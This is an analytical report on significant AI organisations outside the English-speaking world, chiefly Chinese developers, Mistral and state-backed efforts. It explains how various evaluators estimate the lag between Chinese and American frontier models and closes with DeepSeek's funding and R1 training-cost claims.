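# Significant AI organisations outside the English-speaking world and how to assess them

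## Which organisations count as significant, and by what criteria

Some organisations outside the English-speaking world could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or change when and how others build it. Most of them are Chinese, but France has Mistral AI, and governments in the Gulf, South Korea and Japan back national efforts. Anyone planning for AGI, such as a ministry or safety institute, must decide which of these organisations to watch, because nobody can follow them all closely. In China alone, more than a dozen organisations release powerful AI models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

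AGI means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions differ somewhat; Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes it as systems that match or exceed humans on most cognitive tasks. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any released model has reached at a given date; unreleased models don't count. Compute is the computing power available to train and run models. Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. The American rules on AI chips date from October 2022.

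A model's weights are the parameters, learned in training, that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

A non-Anglosphere organisation is one whose headquarters and main research staff are both outside the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland.

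### Four criteria

An organisation is significant, and worth watching, if it meets any one of four criteria: its models are near the frontier, it has the means to keep improving them, it controls an input or distribution channel that others need, or it influences the rules and safety practice that others follow. To build AGI itself, it would need to meet both of the first two.

Capability is the criterion that gets the most press coverage. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 and claimed that it came close to Fable 5, from the American developer Anthropic (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Measuring the gap in months between the leading Chinese and American developers is a separate problem. A rough estimate is enough for deciding which organisations to watch, provided it doesn't rest only on the developer's own claims.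 Meinhardt and colleagues note that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that many leading models perform differently under independent testing than in their developers' reports.

A strong release also shows only that a developer reached that level once. Staying there takes chips, money and researchers, and China is shorter of some of these than others. Yap (2026) writes in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that more than half of the studies at the top AI conference had lead authors based in China. But he also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that US AI companies took in more than $380 billion of venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese start-ups barely a tenth of that. Yap runs the Asian business of a finance company and is arguing for new funding channels, so he has a reason to emphasise the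 funding shortage.

His figures also leave out a good deal. Venture funding is not how Alibaba pays for its models, since it has a large cloud business, and DeepSeek, the Hangzhou laboratory that startled investors in early 2025, has a hedge fund behind it. The shortage bears hardest on companies with neither. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and a loss of $1.87 billion, according to TMTPost's *无人再议AI六小龙*, a Chinese column whose title means roughly "Nobody talks about the six AI dragons any more". (A reported loss can include accounting charges as well as cash spent, so the ratio overstates how fast the money is going, perhaps by a lot.)

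Control of something that others need is the easiest criterion to overlook. Huawei is the clearest example of an organisation that meets it while failing on capability. It makes AI chips that Chinese developers can use in place of Nvidia's. It also releases models, but Interconnects, a newsletter that ranked 19 Chinese laboratories by their open releases in the summer of 2025, judged that these served mostly to show what the chips could do. Someone who chose organisations from a benchmark table would leave out Huawei and miss the chip supply that determines how far many of the others can go. The memory maker CXMT meets the criterion purely as a supplier of parts. Yap writes that it raised its prices for months and refused to relent even when Huawei, one of its largest customers, asked for relief.

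Wide distribution is a different kind of significance. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that models built on Chinese originals made up 63% of new derivative models there. Qwen's reach is very wide, but its users depend less on Alibaba than Huawei's users do on Huawei. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba does next, and needs Alibaba only for the next version.

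Influence on rules and safety practice is the hardest to establish. The clearest cases are organisations that advise regulators, draft standards or run safety tests that others copy. But a developer can also shift practice by example. Whether to publish a model's weights is a safety decision, because nobody can recall them afterwards, and several companies changed their approach within months of DeepSeek's success with its R1 model, published in January 2025. Moonshot, StepFun and MiniMax all began with closed models and turned to open releases after R1, according to Interconnects. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among the most vocal defenders of closed models in China, followed that June. Meinhardt and colleagues also give government support a substantial part in the spread of open models, so the change can't be credited to DeepSeek alone.

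### Cases at the boundary

Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, signed a merger agreement on 16 September 2026. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that the combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, while Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will concentrate on research. Regulators had still to approve the deal. The company counts as part of the Anglosphere because one headquarters is in Canada, and also because Cohere develops the Command models, whereas Aleph Alpha had already stepped back from frontier development. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million in the merged company and will supply it with computing capacity. It is also building a data-centre campus in Germany for up to 100,000 AI chips, which would be the reason to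 include it if it ever belongs on a list of significant organisations.

Manus is harder to classify by country. The company, founded in Beijing, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. In July 2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China from 120 to 40, according to BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in December that it would buy Manus for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it, according to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) asked at the time whether Manus was Chinese, Singaporean or both.

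Manus is outside the Anglosphere whether it counts as Chinese or Singaporean, but the classification matters for judging which government could stop or redirect it. The law firm O'Melveny notes that Beijing's order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a particular legal entity. The firm reads this as a signal that moving the corporate seat abroad does not free a company from Chinese scrutiny if its technology, founders or research came from China. Beijing also barred two of the founders from leaving the country while it investigated. Tencent has since become the largest outside investor, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*, and the parent company closed a round of more than $500 million in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*. Judged by which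 government could stop or redirect it, Manus is therefore Chinese. It is not a candidate to build AGI, because it doesn't train its own base models from scratch.

India is in scope even though English is an official language there, as it is in Singapore. Language is a poor guide because planners need to know which government can regulate a laboratory, supply it or cut it off, and an Indian laboratory is under the Indian government's authority. Being in scope doesn't make an Indian developer significant, and there is little evidence that any is. The open models that Meinhardt and colleagues chart by capability, up to late 2025, come from China, France, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The absence of Indian models isn't decisive, as the chart includes no Korean or Japanese models either.

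For now, India looks more like a customer. In June 2026 US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's most capable models, and the consultant George Chen told Gordon that countries such as India and Singapore could no longer be sure what access they would have. Z.ai, a Beijing developer of open models, is courting governments that have this worry.

### The main candidates

As of October 2026 the organisations outside the Anglosphere with the best claim to attention are these.

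| Country | Type | Candidates | Chief reason to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Independent start-up | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun | Capability |
| China | Platform company | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu, Meituan | Means; distribution |
| China | Chipmaker | Huawei | Control of an input |
| China | State laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety practice |
| France | Independent start-up | Mistral AI | Capability; European alternative |
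| Gulf states, South Korea, Japan | State-backed national effort | National model and computing programmes | Means |

The list of significant organisations will change faster than the criteria for choosing them. Meituan, best known for food delivery, was not among the 19 laboratories that Interconnects ranked in the summer of 2025. A year later it had released LongCat-2.0, a model of 1.6 trillion parameters that it claimed to have trained entirely on Chinese-made processors, and which Gordon rates as level with OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February 2026. Interconnects did include Xiaomi, the phone maker, in its 2025 ranking, but questioned whether its models were more than research. By mid-July 2026 Xiaomi was one of six Chinese companies with models in the top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models.

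Industry insiders have been no better at predicting which organisations will matter. TechNode (2025) reported that in March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, predicted that the Chinese field would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Anyone who then tracked only those three would have stopped watching Moonshot sixteen months before it released Kimi K3.

### The "six AI tigers"

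Older accounts of Chinese AI often start from the six start-ups that Chinese media and investors named the "AI tigers" (or "little dragons"): Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. DeepSeek was never one of them. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* includes it among the originals and leaves out Baichuan, but Meinhardt and colleagues, TechNode, Interconnects and TMTPost all give the six names above. The mistake is understandable, because readers would expect a list of China's leading AI start-ups to include DeepSeek. The label is now of little use because it doesn't.

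Two of the six have also stopped competing to build general-purpose models. Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, told staff in April 2025 that the company would drop them to focus on medical AI, against the wishes of nearly all his co-founders, according to TMTPost. Lee told Bloomberg in 2026 that his own company, 01.AI, no longer builds foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build products) and instead adapts open ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for business customers, The Next Web reports. He said that only companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" could still justify training from scratch.

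The retreat began more than a year before the 2026 interview. Lee announced in January 2025 that 01.AI would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster systems. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to The Decoder, the company stopped training its own large language models altogether after DeepSeek's breakthrough.

It is less clear what happened to the staff. TMTPost reports that 01.AI disbanded its whole pre-training team at the end of 2024 and that the core moved to Alibaba. Lee denied having sold the team, according to Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*. KrASIA reports that the people who trained the largest models moved to a laboratory that 01.AI set up jointly with Alibaba Cloud. These accounts may describe much the same move, and on any of them 01.AI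 no longer meets the capability criterion.

The remaining four are still building general models. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, and Moonshot and StepFun are preparing to follow.

### Who says they are building AGI

American developers talk about AGI constantly, while Chinese developers, according to Brookings, talk about it less and are racing instead towards efficiency, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions. This is evidence that the two men discuss AGI as a turning point, but Brookings quotes neither of them, so it gives little evidence of what they mean by AGI or how soon they expect it.

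The aims of the other developers in the table are mostly unclear. Brookings cites Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of efficient engineering, which is compatible with any aim. Z.ai has declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", but this concerns access rather than the company's aim. Only Baichuan and 01.AI, which dropped out of the competition, have clearly chosen a different aim.

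A company's stated aim is not one of the four criteria, because a company can say little about AGI without having decided against building it. Brookings describes Chinese companies as "rushing to build world-class foundation models", the same work that American developers describe as the road to AGI. It attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency partly to export controls and smaller budgets, which make it nearly impossible to match American companies on compute. A company that says little about AGI because it can't get enough chips could change its plans as soon as it can get more.

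## How the distance to the frontier is measured

Reports published in 2026 put the best Chinese models 3 percent, 6 percent, four months and eight months behind the best American ones. All four figures can be right because they come from different tests on different dates, and a percentage doesn't measure the same thing as a number of months.

Both percentages come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the gap at 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The four-month figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, for open-weight models between January and May 2026.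 The strongest open-weight models in that period came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the figure is also a rough estimate for China. The eight-month figure is CAISI's May 2026 estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Score gaps and time lags

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on one date. A capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and another developer's model reaching it. Converting one into the other requires knowing how fast frontier scores are rising. If American progress speeds up, the score gap grows even when the lag stays the same.

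A lag given in months is usually the time since the frontier reached the follower's current level. The newsletter writer scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (2026). The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it can be much longer. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's July release, scaling01 estimates a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same data suggest that Chinese models will not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027. That is a forward-looking gap of 11 months, with a 90% band of roughly nine to 14 months.

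The 11-month figure is a forecast, but a past example gives firmer evidence. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it when Epoch AI compared the two countries around the end of that year. Epoch later gave a slightly higher score to Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, nine months after o3.

Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a follower's score nearly always falls between those of two American models. scaling01's estimates of the lag are 4.4 months when the follower is matched to the better of the two and 5.3 months when it is matched to the worse. Fitting a trend line through each country's best models avoids this choice and gives a lag of about six months for Kimi K3, but it also smooths over any sudden change of pace, including one that Kimi K3 might represent.

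### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. Epoch calculates the scores using item response theory, which exam designers developed for comparing students and questions. A plain average wouldn't work because testers run different models on different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are far harder than others. A model tested only on easy benchmarks would come out on top.

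1. Epoch collects a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Many cells are empty.
2. It assumes that each model has a single ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, meaning the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability.
3. These numbers predict a score for every pairing of model and benchmark: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).
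4. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The abilities, put on a convenient scale, are the ECI.

The ECI fits model ability and benchmark difficulty jointly, so its estimate of each depends on the other. Chess ratings are circular in the same way, and they work well enough because players meet many common opponents. The ECI likewise needs enough models to have been tested on the same benchmarks.

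Anthropic uses a version of the index, and scaling01 gives an example from it. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130 on Anthropic's scale. Claude 3 Opus has an ability a little lower than that, so it should score just under 50%, and it scored 50.4%.

The formula also shows why percentage scores can mislead. Two models with abilities of 150 and 158 would score 50% and 69% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, they would score 95% and 98%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but the easier benchmark barely shows it because both models score close to 100%. Real results follow a similar pattern. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark and 34 points behind it on a software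 benchmark.

Expressing the gap as a percentage of the ECI doesn't help. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so Epoch could add 100 to every ability and difficulty without changing any predictions. (An earlier edition of Epoch's data lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no margin of error, which suggests that these two models fix the scale.) Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is 5 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. If every ability and difficulty were 100 points lower, the same gap would be 13 percent.

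Neither ChinaTechNews nor China Daily explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates its percentages, though ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a ranking of language models. The fall from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent in October probably reflects real progress if the method stayed constant. Adding percentages from other sources to that series would be misleading. China Daily also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percent in March. Combining that figure with Bloomberg Intelligence's would imply that the gap more than tripled by May and then narrowed again by October, which is very hard to believe.

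### Epoch's estimates in months

Epoch measures how far China lags behind the US on each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag since 2023 averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data stop around December 2025, so the average doesn't include any 2026 models.

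Epoch estimates that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It puts the average score gap at 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

These two numbers don't seem to fit together. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis. At that rate, 8 points would take just under seven months, and even at 15 points a year it would take more than six. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

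The explanation is Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Because benchmark results are noisy, Epoch randomly resamples them many times and refits the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these refits, even if it trails in the rest. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, Epoch's figure rises to six months. The small remaining difference is about what one would expect from using a straight trend line to approximate a frontier that moves in jumps.

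Under the lenient rule, noisier data produce a shorter measured lag, because a weaker model beats a stronger one by luck more often. Six months is the better figure for most purposes, and four months is closer to the shortest lag that the data don't rule out.

The estimates of seven months for China up to 2025 and four months for open-weight models in 2026 use different rules, and the second includes American models, so they don't show that Chinese developers almost halved their lag. Epoch's like-for-like comparison is with its earlier average for open-weight models, which was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and it shows that the lag grew slightly.

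### How CAISI arrives at "months behind"

CAISI also uses item response theory, but it runs the tests itself and fits individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). This formula is simpler than Epoch's because it has no slope. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a domain with many benchmarks can't dominate the result.

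CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460 points between them multiply the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. (As a percentage, DeepSeek's score is 37 percent lower. Kimi K2.6, released the same month, was 5 percent below the same American developer's best on the ECI.)

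CAISI uses release dates to convert the gap from points to months. It plots each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country, and draws a straight line through them. The lag is the horizontal distance between the Chinese and American lines, roughly eight months. Comparing individual models gives the same answer, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

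CAISI's choice of tests matters as much as its statistics. Two of the nine benchmarks it ran on DeepSeek's model are not public. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test how well a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of abstract puzzles. Only a few third parties may have seen that part. CAISI committed to its suite before it knew the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind the frontier.

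However, the suite changes between evaluations. In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* matched that model to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The 15 benchmarks behind the July estimate include no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had trailed badly in May. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may be real, but some of it could come from leaving out abstract reasoning tests.

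### The UK's estimate for cyber

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's AI testing body, measures the gap only in cyber capabilities. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and put them four to seven months behind the closed frontier. For most of 2025, the institute's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

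The two ends of the range come mainly from two kinds of test. The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The longer lag comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

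DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it came out. Its lag on long attacks is therefore more than seven months, and the estimate of "four to seven" months slightly understates how far behind it is. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

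AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from the study, and that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In December 2025, AISI estimated a gap of four to eight months. That estimate covers more than cyber, but it relied on other people's data.

### The Artificial Analysis index and its versions

The score that appears most often in press reports is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. It is a weighted average of results on about ten benchmarks, and the company chooses the weights. As models improve, the company replaces benchmarks that have become too easy, which changes scores even when the models stay the same.

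In August 2026 Kimi K3 had 60 points, three fewer than Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In September the company moved to version 4.3, on which the unchanged Kimi K3 has 44 points, as the German writer Schock (2026) reports in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three benchmarks, dropped a fourth and gave more weight to agentic (multi-step) work. One of the benchmarks introduced in June simulated banking customer service. By September, Artificial Analysis had replaced it with a test of business workflows that uses private questions, and had adopted a newer edition of a test of work in a computer terminal.

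In early November the company rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The standings before and after these changes are below.

| Date (2026) | Version | Chinese model | American model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Before 4.3 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 60 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 3 |
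| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| Late November | After the November rebuild | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

Kimi's October score is from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the November row is from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell eight points between October and November because the index changed. It is harder to tell how much the index change contributed to the rest of the gap's increase from 3 to 18 points, because the leading model also changed, from Opus 5.5 to the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware attributes some of the change to newly added tests, such as one that tracks hallucination, but that test was already in version 4.3.2 of the index in October.

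On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the same model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, compared with 18 in Tom's Hardware. The smaller figure may refer to several closed models together or to a further revision. Tom's Hardware names the models and their scores, so its figure is safer.

American scores can mislead in the same way. Claude Fable 5 had 64.9 points in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 in November. Anyone who plotted both scores on one chart would conclude that Anthropic had made almost no progress in five months.

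Even within one version, the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI can give different gaps for the same model. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the index, or about three months by trend line. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six by trend line. Epoch hadn't yet scored the model, so scaling01 estimated its ECI from early results. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and Chinese developers do comparatively well at both. The index also doesn't weight tests by difficulty. For these reasons scaling01 treats it as a guide to everyday usefulness, which seems right.

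Tom's Hardware also cites some newer estimates in months. Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and in September Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier. The nine months in the article's headline is a projection of how far behind Chinese developers might fall if tighter chip controls and new obstacles to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) slow them down.

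### Faults that benchmarks share

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data, so a model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of solving the problem. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test. The effect on the measured lag depends on which developers do this more. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones. Epoch's four-month estimate therefore probably understates the true lag.

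Chinese developers aren't the only ones who tune their models to tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across a remarkable number of developers, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. It also says that a high ranking on the Artificial Analysis index directly affects some developers' share prices, which gives them a clear incentive to tune for it. Private tests are the best remedy available, but outsiders can't check them.

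Letting models use tools can reverse their ranking on a benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, which a model can answer from memory or with tools such as web search. In Moonshot's own results, relayed by IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 70.0 with tools and 51.1 without, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.7 and 59.8. Kimi seems to make better use of the tools but to have less knowledge of its own, so any claim about which model is ahead on this test needs to specify whether tools were allowed. Agent Arena provides a check from real use because it ranks models by how well users' tasks go. According to the same report, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first there among open-weight models and 13th overall.

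Small details of the set-up also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so it used the prompt. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

Open-weight models are also harder to measure because many companies can host the same one. A host may compress the parameters, which saves a lot of memory but can make the model worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes in its usual format and 1.4 when heavily compressed, according to IT之家. Two people who test the same model through different hosts can therefore get different scores. Artificial Analysis now keeps a separate index of how accurately hosts run models. CAISI avoids the problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, in the compressed format that Z.ai appears to use.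 It checks the set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published results.

These lags measure only released models. Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and Epoch notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. If American developers hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the lag between released models understates the lag between the best models each side has. scaling01 believes they do, and suggests that more thorough American safety testing alone might add a month. That is a guess, since outsiders don't know what Chinese developers are running internally either.

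Even a model's release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 23 October and published its weights on 5 November. Someone measuring how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier would use the first date, but for open-weight models they would use the second, almost two weeks later.

### CAISI and the competing government

CAISI belongs to the US government, which regards China as its rival in AI, and critics can fairly object that it has an interest in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, describes the work in those terms. CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems", and NIST calls it a key part of its efforts to secure American leadership in AI. A long lag would suit officials who want to persuade other countries to buy American. (A short one would suit officials who want tighter export controls, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious.)

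The objection is strongest against PortBench, because only CAISI can run it and DeepSeek's model did badly on it. It is weaker against the method as a whole. CAISI published its formula and most of its scores, used the settings the Chinese developers recommend, and switched off American models' extra safeguards, which downloaded Chinese models don't have. It also reported results favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and beat it on all three mathematics benchmarks.

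Organisations outside the US government also find China behind. On cyber, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in both UK AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's tests. Britain is a close American ally, so UK AISI's result isn't wholly independent, but the two bodies used largely different tests. Epoch, which has no government mandate, also finds a lag, although a shorter one than CAISI's eight months. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

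The most useful check comes from SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator that tested 19 models in November 2026 on agentic coding, mathematical reasoning, long documents, following instructions and avoiding hallucination. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 73.62 points, GPT-6.1 Sol 71.76 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 61.46. A Chinese evaluator has no obvious reason to favour American models, so these results support CAISI's finding that American models lead. They can't confirm the eight-month gap, because they compare scores on only one date.

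Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China's lag behind the United States had fallen to two or three months, from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The earlier figure is almost certainly too high, because the longest lag Epoch has estimated for any day since it began comparing the two countries is 14 months. Zhang gave no method for the figure of two or three months, which is shorter than any lag Epoch, CAISI or UK AISI has measured for China's leading models in 2026.

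## DeepSeek and the tests of its claims

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he already ran. High-Flyer uses computer models to trade, and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls of October 2022. The fund's money and chips let DeepSeek do research for almost three years without outside investors. DeepSeek (2026) describes itself on its website as "focused on building world-leading general artificial intelligence", stating its aim more plainly than most Chinese developers do.

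The company was also small. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 staff in January 2025. DeepSeek now aims to at least double staffing across its departments, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

### Outside money

DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in June 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion), according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Liang put in about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. DeepSeek then set out to raise another 50 billion in a second round. It doubled that target within half a month, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. It ended up raising 105.5 billion, at a valuation of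 615.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) including the new money.

DeepSeek had disclosed no details of the second round by 20 November, when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified the investors from company registration records. The records list 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds the new investors' stake, and give its share of DeepSeek's operating company as 17.265%. That is close to the 17.1% implied by the reported sums (105.5 billion out of 615.5 billion). Such records are good evidence of ownership, but they don't show how DeepSeek will spend the money.

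The new investors have very little control. World Journal reports that most of them, though not the national-level state fund, have no vote, and that DeepSeek gives them limited information. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnership. DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to Reuters' *Chinesisches KI-Start-up DeepSeek sammelt laut Insider 15 Milliarden Dollar ein*. A listing would require DeepSeek to publish accounts, which it has never had to do.

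### R1 and the $5.6 million

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors feared that good models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

Much of that fear rested on a training cost of about $5.6 million, which was for V3, the general model from which DeepSeek made R1. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers V3's final training run, and DeepSeek said in the report that it excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Turning V3 into R1 cost another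 $294,000 on the same basis, according to a paper DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025.

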